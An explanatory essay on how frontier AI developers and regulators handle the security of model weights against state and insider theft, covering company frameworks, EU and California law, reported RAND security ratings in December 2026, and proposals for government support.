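The threshold for automated AI research is high. A model would have to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress would have to double for reasons that probably include automation. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second test would not count a case in which AI kept progress steady while other sources of progress slowed. That test is reasonable for detecting runaway acceleration, but less so for triggering security measures, because a rival state would want a model that did most of a company's research whether or not the overall pace had doubled.

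Some of the year's changes were improvements. By April, Anthropic had launched its moonshot projects, which explore unconventional defences against the best-resourced attackers. In July it stopped requiring that all staff with ordinary clearance receive its full risk reports, because some of the contents were too sensitive to share so widely. It must still share them with at least 200 employees.

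### The other four developers

Anthropic's main competitors published their frameworks or major revisions of them in 2025:

| Framework | Attackers it names | What triggers stronger security |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | No particular class | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement; at "Critical", OpenAI halts development until it has defined adequate safeguards |
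| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) | Those in RAND's levels | SL2 for models that could seriously help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for speeding up AI research, SL4 for automating it |
| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) | No particular class | Ability to help significantly with one of several listed catastrophes, or to make one possible |
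| xAI, *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) | Motivated non-state actors | One standard for all critical model information |

Google DeepMind's version is the easiest for outsiders to check, because anyone can look up what RAND expects of each security level. Some of the commitments are modest. For example, a model that could help someone make a mass-casualty weapon would get SL2, which RAND does not expect to stop a crime syndicate or an insider.

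xAI's standard leaves out states by implication. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as this was technically feasible and commercially practicable, which gives an outsider very little to hold the company to. OpenAI listed sensible controls, including overlapping defences and regular outside audits, but without a named attacker it is hard to say when they would be enough.

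OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. Anthropic's protection also depends partly on what its rivals do, so each of these three leading developers has a reason to wait for the others.

### What the law requires in Europe and California

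Legislation could break this deadlock by binding every developer at once. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. The voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply.

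A company that signs the code must set a security goal stating which attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover insiders, outside attackers who do not work for states, and any other attackers the company expects. A draft from March 2025 required at least RAND's SL3 or an equivalent, but the final code sets no minimum level. A developer could therefore leave state attackers out of its goal by saying it does not expect them, although a frontier developer would struggle to say so convincingly.

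The code requires signatories to keep a register of every device and location where they store weights, which would deal with forgotten copies. They must also encrypt weights in storage and in transit, use confidential computing where feasible, screen staff who could reach the weights, and have outsiders test their defences. They may substitute other measures that achieve the same purpose. A model is exempt if the weights of a more capable model are already free to download.

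Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed the chapter that contains these rules. Meta refused to sign but must still obey the Act. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine these providers began in August 2026.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. It applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but the law sets no minimum level of security. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

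Anthropic meets legal requirements such as this law through compliance frameworks separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, so a reader who wants to know what California could enforce has to consult those frameworks.

The two sets of rules differ most in what they require after a theft. Signatories of the European code have to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days. In California, where many of the leading developers have their headquarters, the category of "critical safety incident" that covers weight theft applies only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If an intelligence service quietly copied a model and used it for research, the theft might therefore never have to be reported there.

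### The December 2026 reviews

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The Israeli news site ynet gives the same range in *חשש בארה"ב* (2026).

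Brianna Rosen, a former official of the US National Security Council who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what is necessary against a state like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to" (quoted in Mehta, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

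Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews and said RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. Faisal reports that Reuters could not independently verify the story and that neither company immediately responded to its request for comment.

But in its August risk report, Anthropic had already described sophisticated insiders and states using new chains of zero-days as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It acknowledged that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4, which was already more than a year old, or for anything stronger. It added that no frontier developer met the necessary standard and that Anthropic was investing heavily to reach it. Anthropic therefore does not yet claim to protect its weights under the strong version of RAND's zero-day assumption.

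This admission deserves more weight than the anonymous sources because Anthropic's staff can see its systems, and the company has no obvious reason to make its security look worse than it is. There is less public evidence about OpenAI, mainly the two sources, Rosen's judgement and incidents such as the Hacktron break-in, covered in CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. The break-in showed that a small team could get inside OpenAI, but not that they could have taken a model.

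On 2 December, earlier in the week the reviews appeared, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a significant threat to cryptographic systems. A spy might need to steal only a few pages of mathematics to obtain those discoveries, and a rating of how well a company protects its weights is little evidence of how well it protects such a short document.

### How much a rating can show

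RAND does not present its security levels as a compliance standard, so they have no official pass mark, and two competent reviewers could disagree about whether a company had reached SL3.

Companies rated "just below level 3" could also differ widely in security. If SL3 consisted of 50 measures and a company had an independent 98 per cent chance of having each one fully in place, it would have only a 36 per cent chance of having all 50. One company might fall short because it patches some laptops a day late, and another because hundreds of researchers can copy the weights. Both could get the same rating, although the second is in far more danger.

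Anthropic's complaint about access matters because RAND's rule requires testing the inner layers of defence separately, which a reviewer without internal access cannot do. The rating may therefore be too low, if the reviewer missed defences that outsiders cannot see, or too high, if those defences have flaws the reviewer never found.

Reviews with full access would be more informative, but even a company's own staff can overlook a failed control. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August a previously unnoticed 11-month gap in the classifiers that screen for chemical and biological misuse, and revised a past risk assessment because of it. The gap did not affect the security of weights, but it shows why somebody has to test a control after a company has announced it.

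The external reviews Anthropic has promised would only partly meet this need. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, must see almost everything in the risk report, and will publish their comments. Anthropic requires such a review only when a report has significant redactions and covers a model that can automate AI research, though the trust that oversees the company can ask for one at other times. The reviewers judge the report's reasoning and do not have to attack the systems. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not how well they worked.

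A public summary of each review could make ratings much more useful without helping attackers. It could give the review's date, the systems it covered, whether the reviewers had internal access and attacked each layer, and whether any failure would have let someone reach the weights. The details of each flaw could stay confidential. Outsiders could then tell whether a company at level 3 had improved since its last review or had just found a more lenient reviewer.

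Based on the reported rating, both companies can probably stop many criminals, but neither has yet shown that it can stop state attackers. This evidence is too limited to estimate the probability of theft.

### Starting before the threshold

Mehta, citing Rosen, reports that to do better, the companies would have to isolate more systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. These steps could slow the development of new models, so the companies have been reluctant to take all of them.

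The SL5 Task Force plans to start now on facilities and hardware so that SL5 is available by 2028 or 2029. This conflicts with most of the frameworks, under which a developer waits for a model to cross a threshold before strengthening security, and so has the dangerous model first. If a secure data centre took 30 months to build, a developer that started in December 2026 would have it in June 2029. One that waited until a model crossed the threshold would have to keep that model somewhere less secure for two and a half years, or stop using it.

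Developers that start early may pay for protection that turns out to be unnecessary or out of date. The standard is still a draft, and some of the chips it requires do not exist. If the stricter construction added 5 per cent to the price of a $10 billion campus, keeping the option of SL5 open would cost $500 million before any secure accelerators were installed. That is a lot to pay for an option, but replacing an unsuitable campus would cost 20 times as much. The case for starting now is therefore strongest for walls, shielding and room layouts, which are hard to change later, and weakest for equipment that a developer can replace.

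### Who should pay

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, proposes a national programme to reach SL5. The economic case for public involvement is that a developer bears only part of the cost of a theft. Suppose that losing a model would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion, and that security measures costing $1 billion a year would cut the yearly chance of theft by ten percentage points. On average, the measures would save the developer $200 million a year and everyone else $2 billion. The developer would lose money by buying them, even though their total benefit would be more than twice their cost.

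This reasoning supports either a subsidy or a legal requirement. Neuberger favours a requirement. The usual argument for this is that companies that profit from a dangerous product should pay to make it safe. If taxpayers paid the full cost, a developer would have less reason to ask whether a model was worth the risk of building.

Some people doubt that private firms can or should pay to defend against foreign intelligence services, because this is normally a government's job. A developer that spends heavily on security may also fall behind one that doesn't, so a requirement in one country could favour competitors elsewhere.

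The government could reasonably take on the work that benefits every developer, such as research on tamper-resistant chips, while each company pays for its own buildings and guards and accepts slower research. Asking taxpayers to pay for SL3 measures would be hard to justify, because RAND thought companies could reach that level with existing technology, and the measures would protect the companies themselves from criminals.

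### What only a government can supply

Rosen wants the US government to give AI companies classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. An intelligence agency may know which groups are targeting a developer, which supplier they have compromised or which product they can exploit. A company cannot lawfully buy this information. With it, a developer could remove a vulnerable product before an attack, even if the flaw was a zero-day not yet known to the public.

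Sharing classified warnings with a developer is difficult. Only staff with security clearances can receive them, and they may not be able to tell the engineers why they want a system switched off. The agency may also hesitate to share them because a sudden change at the developer could reveal to the attacker that somebody is watching. If the agency uses the same zero-day for its own spying, it has a further reason to keep quiet.

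Governments can also check an applicant's history against intelligence and law-enforcement records that private employers cannot see. This would help most against planted agents, whose references and qualifications may be flawless. But clearances can take many months and are largely closed to foreign citizens, who make up a considerable part of the AI workforce. A developer could limit the problem by requiring clearances only for the few people who can change how the innermost defences work.

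An agency with offensive hackers could test a developer's defences with tools close to those a rival state would use. Ordinary security firms seldom have such tools, so a developer that passes their tests has learned little about whether it could withstand OC5 attackers. Only a government can arrest spies, expel diplomats or threaten retaliation, which could deter some states from trying to steal weights.

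In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called for a centre to share threat information about AI and for new technical standards for high-security data centres. Those data centres are meant for military and intelligence work, so a commercial developer's main servers would not automatically benefit from the standards.

Any of this help would give officials a closer view of a developer's defences, and possibly a way past them. A developer that also wants to keep its weights from its own government should agree with the agency in writing on what it may see, and should keep sole control of the decryption keys and of access approvals.
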